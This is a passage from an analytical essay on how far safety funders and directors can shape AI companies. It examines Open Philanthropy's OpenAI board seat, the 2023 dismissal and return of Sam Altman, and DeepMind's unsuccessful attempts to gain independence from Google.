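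On paper, this strengthened Karnofsky's position. A minority of the eight directors would be at most three, so at least five could vote on such a conflict. His vote would count for between an eighth and a fifth of the total in decisions about a company that could become enormous.

But the new structure also let in investors whose money OpenAI needed far more than Open Philanthropy's. Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, about 33 times the grant. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, says that several Microsoft executives had agreed to an initial investment, but Bill Gates still objected. OpenAI's game-playing systems and robotic hand had not impressed him. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. The nearest thing OpenAI had was GPT-2, an early language model,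 so its researchers decided to train a larger one on more data, hoping to win him over.

Microsoft had no seat of its own on OpenAI's board at the time, although LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards. The prospect of Microsoft's money still affected which model OpenAI built next, and no one has publicly shown that Karnofsky's vote did as much. OpenAI's researchers may well have wanted a larger language model anyway, so the episode doesn't prove that Gates changed the direction of the research. But it suggests that a funder's influence depends heavily on how much money the company still hopes to receive.

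According to Hao, some members of Dario Amodei's team concluded after the deal that Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. If they were right, even full-time employees had misunderstood OpenAI's most important contract, and a part-time director would have needed to be unusually well informed to understand it better.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, and she and Dario had left OpenAI and were building Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time. Loeber narrowed down the date by noticing that his name disappeared from the company's website between October and November.

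After about four and a half years, Open Philanthropy lost its own vote because of a family relationship that it had disclosed in its first announcement. It had published no plan for what would happen if that relationship became a conflict of interest. There is no public sign that Altman or Microsoft pushed Karnofsky out.

The relationship may have been awkward well before Karnofsky resigned. The programmer Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a New York Times report that a senior scientist who later formed Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They failed, and then left. Karnofsky was a director throughout this period, but his role in the dispute is not public. If he had supported the researchers, his colleagues could have put it down to family loyalty, but if he had stood aside, the safety funder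 would have had no vote on who should run the company.

OpenAI appointed Helen Toner to the board on 8 September 2021. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's announcement (2021) quoted warm welcomes from Altman and Brockman, and Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. The announcement did not mention Karnofsky or a seat reserved for a funder.

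Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose her as his replacement. Her old job and the timing make that plausible, and many people have since repeated it as fact. But the public record does not show who proposed her, or that Open Philanthropy could have insisted on her appointment or replaced her later. She was an ally in that she shared the funder's concern about advanced AI, but she had her own judgement and her own employer. OpenAI also did not announce any arrangement for her like Karnofsky's weekly visits.

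Earlier that year Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had also joined to add expertise in public policy (OpenAI, 2021). After Karnofsky left, the board had nine members, so Toner had one vote in nine. Three of the nine then left within about six months of each other. Hoffman stepped down in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments, but a reader of Loeber's essay, citing Semafor's reporting, wrote that Altman had forced him out. Zilis resigned in March, and Hurd left in July to run for president.

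The remaining six directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats. According to Willison's summary of the reporting, they had been fighting for more than a year, partly over this.

This deadlock helped the safety-minded directors. Toner's share of the vote rose from a ninth to a sixth. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the three outside directors needed only one of their votes to form a majority. McCauley, another outside director, sat with Toner on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that, according to Loeber, got most of its early money from Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought the board would have been less likely to dismiss Altman in November 2023 if even one of the three departed directors had stayed.

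The directors most sympathetic to Open Philanthropy's aims came closest to controlling OpenAI two years after Open Philanthropy's representative had left the board, because other directors had resigned and nobody could agree on successors. Open Philanthropy had negotiated none of this, and one or two new appointments would have ended their near-control.

### What the directors didn't hear

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In recorded testimony played to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Toner said she had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, The Verge reported (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things," but she took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that she described a broader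 pattern of directors lacking information about major developments.

Toner had made the same complaint, along with others, in a podcast interview two years earlier. She alleged that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety practices, and that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident, and that the four directors who dismissed him stopped believing him only after years of such incidents.

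The allegation about the fund shows how a good conflict-of-interest rule can fail when directors don't know who owns what. OpenAI's 2019 safeguard excluded directors with a stake in the company from certain votes, though owning the fund may not have counted as a stake.

Other directors support Toner's account of ChatGPT's release. Zilis testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with them, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley told the court directors had little confidence in the information they received.

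None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to defend that decision. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Zilis had sent Altman a message of support after his dismissal, so she and Toner were hardly on the same side in 2023, and they still agree that the board had no warning. The directors did hear about some sensitive matters, though. Zilis recalled questioning a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested.

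OpenAI responded to Toner's 2024 podcast interview by objecting that she "continues to revisit these issues". According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*, it also cited an independent review, which concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This reply addresses the reasons for the dismissal but doesn't contradict the claim that the directors had no warning of ChatGPT's launch.

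The silence may have been innocent, because boards seldom approve individual products and managers who expected little from a chatbot might not have thought to mention it. For a safety funder, the effect is much the same whether managers hide a release or forget to bring it up. Directors have a legal right to ask for almost any document, but they are unlikely to ask about a release they don't know about.

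All of this testimony is about the years after Karnofsky left. He may have been much better informed than Toner, since he planned to attend staff meetings about once a week and had shared a house with two of the researchers. If so, his information came from habits and friendships that he could not pass on to whoever took his seat.

### Karnofsky's own verdict

Karnofsky discussed the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before OpenAI's board crisis. He said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time", and that taking part in early decisions had brought benefits. He did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he called the question highly debatable. He also acknowledged that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare.

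Overall, he seems to have ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better decisions, but a transcript of the interview has a "don't" in that sentence, which makes his meaning unclear. The rest of his answer is favourable, so the "don't" is probably a slip by him or the transcriber. If he meant it, he was ranking the grant somewhere in the middle.

Karnofsky was judging his own decision, and in that answer he named no choice that OpenAI made differently because of him. But he was claiming early advisory influence, which a board's later failure to control its chief executive would not disprove. He could have done useful work between 2017 and 2021 even if the seat gave Open Philanthropy no lasting power.

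### Granted, kept and informed

OpenAI quickly gave Karnofsky the board seat it had promised. On this evidence, a funder should put the chance of being granted an ordinary board seat close to one, at least by a young nonprofit that likes the funder. But nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy ever had a right to choose the next director. A funder who counts on influence ten years ahead is relying mainly on that right, and should estimate the chance of getting it separately.

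The evidence on *kept* is better than the usual account suggests. Open Philanthropy had its own director for four and a half years, and a sympathetic former employee still had a vote when the crisis came, so it would be a mistake to score the case as a plain failure on this factor. But the funder had no known means of ensuring that someone sympathetic would still have a vote, and it lost its own over a conflict of interest it could have foreseen. Altman offered the seat so casually in 2017 that Open Philanthropy might easily have secured a clause letting it name a replacement without ties to a competitor.

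Toner's experience counts most against the estimate for *informed*. She had a full vote on the board that controlled OpenAI, yet she learned of ChatGPT, its most important product, at the same time as the public. A funder in 2017 could have asked OpenAI to notify every director in writing before releasing any new system, which would have covered ChatGPT without anyone having to predict it.

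## November 2023: the OpenAI board uses its power and loses it

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. The legal power to dismiss a chief executive is about as strong as any a safety funder could hope for its allies to hold, so the reversal is the most important evidence on whether a board's decision will last.

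### The legal position

MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, pointed out that investors in OpenAI's for-profit company had no board-level power and that the nonprofit's directors did not have to consult them. Those directors could remove the chief executive by majority vote. They also chose their own colleagues and successors, so no shareholder or employee could vote them out.

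David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's side had already accepted his main point. WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI's new directors hired to review the crisis, found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, so the board did not lose for lack of legal authority.

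### Why four directors wanted Altman out

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had spent at least a year considering whether to remove Altman. He testified that it hadn't seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman, until several directors left in quick succession. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes how he compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" for the board. Most of the screenshots in his 52-page document came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

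*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces deposition answers in which Tasha McCauley, one of the three outside directors, agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three concerned the internal safety board that reviewed new models. By her account, Altman misrepresented which improvements to GPT-4 the safety board had approved, did not disclose that a test in India had gone ahead without its review, and falsely claimed that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo. The other incidents included his stalling on adding an AI safety expert to the board of directors and his failure to warn the directors about ChatGPT.

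The sixth incident helps to explain the timing. In October 2023 Helen Toner, another outside director, published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman allegedly told a colleague that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board, which McCauley denied saying. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), explained that removing Toner would have left five directors, with a majority made up of Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, who could then have appointed a sympathetic director, and then others. Sutskever admitted that he had at one point supported her removal.

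Gwern was inferring the directors' motives, but his count of the votes is right. The outside directors had a majority only while Sutskever sided with them and Toner remained on the board, and they could not count on either for long.

### From the vote to the settlement

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that the document the four directors signed on Thursday 16 November also made Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they told Altman by video call that he was fired. Brockman, who chaired the board, wasn't on the call, and the directors removed him from the board as well. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company that day, and several senior researchers also left.

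Over the weekend, OpenAI told its employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with its financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. This ruled out most of the explanations that might have persuaded employees to accept such a sudden decision.

By Sunday the directors were negotiating over Altman's return. In text messages that Field describes, Altman told Murati that Adam D'Angelo, the third outside director, was trying to get the others to agree on a new board. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo his proposal didn't work. The messages also indicate that Murati had by then tried to rehire Altman herself. The board issued a statement standing by its decision, and overnight it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch,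 who became the third person to run OpenAI since Friday morning.

Microsoft announced the same night that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it was willing to hire everyone else at OpenAI too. On Monday employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of the day. The Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but there is little doubt that most of the company signed.

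Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever signed too, although he was still on the board whose resignation it demanded, and he said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him, and they still had all their legal power when they gave in.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board.

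The directors got two concessions in return. Altman and Brockman came back to the company without their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after less than four months off it.

### Why a lawful decision failed

The vote took away Altman's job title at once, but to change who ran OpenAI, the directors also needed its executives to take instructions from somebody else. Murati was the obvious person to ask. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could do that herself by telling her team that her own complaints had helped to bring the decision about, but that Murati didn't realize she had this influence.

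McCauley said she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Employees had this vivid story from the two people they had been working for, and a vague public statement from directors many of them hardly knew. Murati could have contradicted the story with authority, but she kept quiet about her role.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees then made it easy for them to leave. People who resign in protest normally give up a salary, colleagues and an interesting project, but OpenAI's employees could expect to keep all three by moving together to Microsoft.

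By then, the board's remaining threat was to let the company collapse. The employees' letter alleged that the directors had said OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something like this after executives warned that the company wouldn't survive without Altman. A charity set up to make AI beneficial might be right to close a company that was making it dangerous, but in November 2023 the researchers would have resumed their work at Microsoft, outside the control of any nonprofit board. The directors would therefore have lost their own control without stopping the technology.

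### Where the pressure came from

The staff threatened to quit, which would have left the board in charge of a company with no employees. The board could not replace hundreds of specialists in a few days, and no judge would have ordered the staff to keep working. It could only try to persuade them to stay, but it had prepared almost nothing that might convince them.

Many of them also stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The board's decision put both that sale and the value of their shares at risk. During Microsoft's talks about hiring the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them, according to Heath. If current staff held all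 of the $25 billion, that averaged about $32 million each, and the nonprofit had no comparable sum to offer.

Money doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite having about $4 billion in vested shares. He testified that he wasn't worried about losing them, and that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Other employees may have signed because they admired Altman, resented the secrecy or followed their colleagues. But signing also protected the value of their shares, so the board could not count on self-interest to deter anyone from doing it.

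Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's funding and the computing power on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. It didn't have to threaten to withdraw either. During the crisis, Nadella said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reported his explanation that "below" meant the computing power, "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and "around" meant its service for software developers. He said he had made the remark to reassure people who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

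A filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, helps to explain Nadella's confidence. It describes a 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Musk's lawyers wanted to portray Microsoft as dominant, but if their description is correct, Microsoft could have continued with the existing models and most of the people who built them. OpenAI's directors had no other supplier of Microsoft's size and no time to find one.

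Nadella was also protecting himself. He testified that Altman's group had started talking about founding a new company, and that he wanted to keep the team's talent "one way or the other". Hiring the whole team was a fallback for Microsoft, which had spent years building products around OpenAI. The offer was still enough to defeat the board, because employees only needed to believe it was real.

Public opinion threatened the directors' standing with everyone whose cooperation they needed. Other technology leaders backed Altman, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of his return. The board's short announcement left people to guess why it had dismissed him, and some guesses were far more dramatic than the truth. On Sunday the directors said that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented them from supervising the company, but again they gave no example.

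The directors had examples, but may not have been able to use them safely. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, who still worked at the company and was by then trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had not checked her account with most of the other people it mentioned, because it hadn't occurred to him. Publishing his document would have exposed the directors' main source and risked a public denial from anyone it described wrongly.

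### The talks with Anthropic

While the board was losing control of OpenAI's management, it discussed merging the company with Anthropic and making Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Toner confirmed the discussions in her testimony and called the idea "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," Field and Lopatto reported.

Sutskever recalled a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He was unhappy with the idea, and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He could not say which side had approached the other first. The Marketing AI Institute noted that Toner publicly disputed his account after the transcript came out. Neither Sutskever nor Toner disputes that the talks took place, and the talks ended quickly.

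A merger might have given the board the experienced leadership team it lacked, along with that team's own researchers. But it would have taken months, and the directors had perhaps two days before their staff left. It would also have handed OpenAI to people who had quit after an earlier attempt to remove Altman. Employees who already suspected a coup would probably have seen the merger as proof. The merger would have been embarrassing for a safety funder too, because Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei.

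### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board and ruled out product safety as a reason. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

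One reason to treat the review with caution is that the committee overseeing it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's ability to be impartial, partly because Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis. OpenAI also released only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024), and the former director Shivon Zilis complained at the trial that the public never learned what had really happened.

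But several of the findings favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the board's much-criticised public statement had described its reasons accurately, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. The criticisms of the process match the directors' testimony. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman, looked at either man's personnel file or consulted Microsoft.

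The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents involved safety reviews. The two accounts are consistent if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews but had not concluded that any particular model was dangerous. Murati likewise described her complaints as entirely about management. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that her main worry was that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

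This limits what a safety funder can learn from the case. No board is known to have dismissed the head of a leading AI company because a particular model was too dangerous to release. Employees who cared about safety might have supported such a decision, especially if the directors could show them the test results. Others might have resisted even harder if the dismissal also meant cancelling a profitable product. The crisis does show that directors who no longer believe what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews may be unable to replace that executive.

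### Would a better-prepared board have won?

Governance experts who spoke to MacLellan during the crisis disagreed about whether OpenAI's structure could ever have worked. One, Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, thought the structure was sensible but suggested that the pressure to make money from the technology may have been too great. On this view, any board in the same position would have lost. The employees' shares, Microsoft's computing power and Microsoft's rights to the models were all in place before the directors made their announcement.

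The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever supports this view. They had supplied many of the board's reasons, so they didn't need the board to explain them. Murati still thought her criticisms were right when she testified, and said the problems had continued after Altman's return. Yet both signed the letter. If the two executives who knew most about the case against Altman wanted him back, a fuller explanation might not have won over the other 745 people who signed.

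The opposite view is that this particular board lost because it prepared and explained its decision badly. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the directors might have made the right decision but undermined their own goals by carrying it out poorly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati said the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

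Murati and Sutskever's change of sides also fits this view. Each feared that OpenAI was about to fall apart, and whether it did depended on how many people left. An employee who expects 97 per cent of her colleagues to leave has little reason to stay, even if she agrees with the board. If she expects only 10 per cent to leave, she can safely keep her job and shares. Small differences on the first day could therefore have led to very different results by Monday. If Murati had sided with the directors on Friday and explained what she had told them, some of the first 500 people might not have signed, and the later ones would have had less reason to follow.

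This second explanation is more convincing than the claim that defeat was certain, but it should reassure a funder only a little, because thorough preparation would have made the plan harder to keep secret. Sutskever sent his document only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing format, because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Consulting Nadella would have revealed the plan to someone who turned out to be firmly on Altman's side. If Altman had found out early, he could have tried to win back Sutskever, whose vote the others needed.

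Some preparation carried less risk. The directors could have had a lawyer check the main allegations and draft a statement with two or three documented examples. They could also have refused to proceed until Murati, who already knew about the complaints, promised to defend the decision in public. If she had declined, they would have learned before the vote that they had no one to run the company.

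### What the crisis implies for *used* and *upheld*

If every such board is bound to lose, a dismissal has almost no chance of being upheld, and better directors can't change that. Directors should then also be less likely to use their power or threaten to. The funder would have to change the sources of pressure on the board, for example by limiting the company's dependence on one supplier of computing power.

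If preparation matters, the funder can raise the chance that a board's action stands. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-prepared dismissal would succeed 60 per cent of the time and a badly prepared one 10 per cent, and that directors prepare well in two cases out of five. The overall chance of success is then 30 per cent. If the funder thinks it equally likely that preparation makes no difference and only 5 per cent of dismissals succeed, its estimate falls to 17.5 per cent. Paying for independent lawyers and a crisis plan might raise the share of well-prepared dismissals to nine in ten. That would raise the estimate to 30 per cent, even if the funder still considers both views equally likely.

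But taking time to prepare can make directors less likely to dismiss a chief executive at all. By the time they finish a complete inquiry, the board's majority may have changed or the dangerous product may already be on sale. Directors also know that Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and with them any chance to advise OpenAI from inside. A director who expects several more years of useful influence may reasonably wait for something worse before voting for a dismissal, and then never find a case that seems bad enough.

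Yet the directors of 2023 did act against a popular chief executive at one of the most valuable private companies in the world, so a funder should not assume that directors with real power will always be too timid to use it. But their action depended on an unusual combination of circumstances, including three departed directors who had not been replaced and a senior employee willing to vote against his boss.

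Dismissing a chief executive is also the action most likely to unite a company against its board. Delaying one product by three months would give employees less reason to resign and Microsoft less reason to hire them all. The November 2023 reversal is therefore strong evidence for a low estimate of *upheld* when directors try to remove a successful founder, but much weaker evidence when they use a narrower power.

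## DeepMind's attempts to win independence from Google

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to act but could not make their decision last. The founders of DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, never obtained such legal power. Unlike safety funders, they ran the company whose conduct they wanted to safeguard, and they did most of their bargaining after selling it. But like many safety funders, they asked an owner to give up some control over a valuable AI company, and they kept asking for years.

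### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the company's sale to Google, which paid $600 million. He didn't have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. His bargaining position was as good as it would ever be, and he used it to get Google to accept two conditions.

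One was a board to oversee safety. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drafted it. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, and a person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the other members' names were not public.

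On that description, the agreement had two weaknesses. It covered only AGI, which nobody had built and for which researchers have never agreed on a test, so Google could use everything DeepMind made in the meantime. Enforcement was also doubtful because Google became DeepMind's only shareholder. A company's owner can normally replace its directors, so it can usually prevent the company from suing it. The early investors, including Jaan Tallinn, had sold their shares and no longer had a vote. Unless the contract let an outsider enforce it, the founders were relying on Google to keep its word.

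The other condition barred military use of DeepMind's technology, and some accounts extend it to surveillance. A 2025 TIME profile of Hassabis reported that he had insisted on this condition as a contractual clause, and that it had "quietly disappeared" after several corporate restructurings. Neither company has published the clause or explained when it lapsed. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory went on to build the Gemini models. The clause may have become hard to enforce because DeepMind's technology could no longer be separated from the rest of Google's.

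### Google's return to military work

For several years the clause hardly mattered, because Google had a similar rule for the whole company. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The same year, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

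Google removed the two prohibitions in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He told Axios that Google's values had not changed and that the benefits of any project still had to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). Perrigo (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition. He said no, arguing that the world had become much more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments.

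Hassabis may be right about the world. A rule from 2014 can become a bad one, and an organisation that could never revise its promises would make fewer of them. But weighing benefits against harms case by case is a different commitment from ruling something out in advance, because Google can satisfy the new test whenever its own executives judge the benefits large enough.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal. The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's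 lawful operational decisions. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, argued that these restrictions are not binding. Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind and resigned over the deal, so he is a committed critic, but the lack of a veto supports his reading.

*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from July 2026, calls Google's deal with the Pentagon a cautionary tale, since Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like it would happen. By the time of the deal, both that clause and the company-wide rule that had duplicated it were gone, so Google did not have to break a contract with DeepMind to sign it.

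Google still showed some restraint. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. Turner, who cites Bloomberg's report of the episode, accepts that the review sometimes affects what Google does. He adds that a review can't cover uses that Google never hears about, which is likely to be the usual situation on a classified network.

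### From the SpaceX meeting to the end of the talks

The fullest account of the founders' campaign is *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Hassabis cooperated with the book, so it probably presents the talks much as he remembers them.

The safety board that Google had promised met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's SpaceX. By the end of that year, Musk had helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. One of the people best placed to advise DeepMind on safety had become a competitor, and showing him its plans again would have been awkward. It isn't clear whether this board was the same body as Hodson's Ethics Board. If it was, the panel with solid legal backing had not met for more than three years when Hodson described it.

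The founders then proposed a stronger arrangement, as Google was reorganising itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind would have a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the two companies disagreed, each would need two of the three independents to reach a majority of five. Alphabet could therefore lose a vote about a laboratory it owned outright, but DeepMind's founders could lose too, so the proposal was more than a bid for their own power. Much would have depended on who chose the independent members and their successors, a question over which OpenAI's board later deadlocked.

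By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that is usually not binding. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran its parent company, Alphabet, sympathised with DeepMind, and Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. But Pichai ran the business that expected to use the technology, and the term sheet went unsigned despite Page's sympathy.

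The founders prepared to leave instead. They planned to raise $5 billion, and Reid Hoffman, later an OpenAI director, pledged $1 billion of it. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 after earning £54 million from other Alphabet companies, so it was spending roughly $430 million a year. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted more than eleven years. It would have run out much sooner if DeepMind had tried to compete in training large language models, for which OpenAI eventually took $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

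In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about a plan for independence from Google, but the plan fell through ten days later. The announcement is the clearest sign that the founders believed they had an agreement, since they are unlikely to have raised their employees' hopes for a proposal they expected to lose. They knew Google well and had been negotiating with it for about two years, yet they still misjudged how close they were to a deal.

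A second term sheet followed in 2018, this time including $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about three and a half times DeepMind's 2017 spending. The deal would have given DeepMind some independence without having to find new investors, but it also collapsed.

Google's handling of a smaller promise that year was discouraging. In 2016 Suleyman had written that patient data from DeepMind's health division, which worked with British hospitals, would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent and that the change did not let Google use the data for other products. Even if those terms honored Suleyman's promise, it had not stopped Google from taking over the division.

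The division also had a panel of independent reviewers. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, one of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. He had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head defended the panel by saying that members were free to speak in public. If Bracken's account is right, one of the founders who wanted Google to accept independent directors was unwilling to give reviewers similar powers in the part of DeepMind that he ran.

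The talks ended in April 2021, when Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort had failed. Parmy Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal the following month, and *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarised her report. The proposals had included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The managers argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

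Hassabis told the staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) adds that Suleyman sat on that board and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. But Suleyman had moved to Google the year before. Six years before accepting this arrangement, the founders had proposed a board on which Google's side would hold a third of the seats.

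### Why Google could refuse

Google owned DeepMind's intellectual property and held its employees' contracts. If the founders had left, they would have had to start again without the code and trained systems they had developed there, and each researcher would have had to decide whether to follow them. The 2014 agreement may have restricted what Google could do with any future AGI, but that would not have entitled the founders to take the existing work elsewhere.

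Leaving early was also expensive, because the founders and early employees had to stay for an agreed period to collect their full compensation from the sale. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years. Hodson put the value of Hassabis's stock at about £100 million. He thought Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his life's work, but the researchers Hassabis needed to bring with him may have felt differently.

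A threat to resign is about as strong as the alternative available to the people making it. OpenAI's employees won with the same kind of threat in November 2023, partly because Microsoft was ready to hire them, but DeepMind's founders had a pledge for only a fifth of the money they wanted and no rights to the technology.

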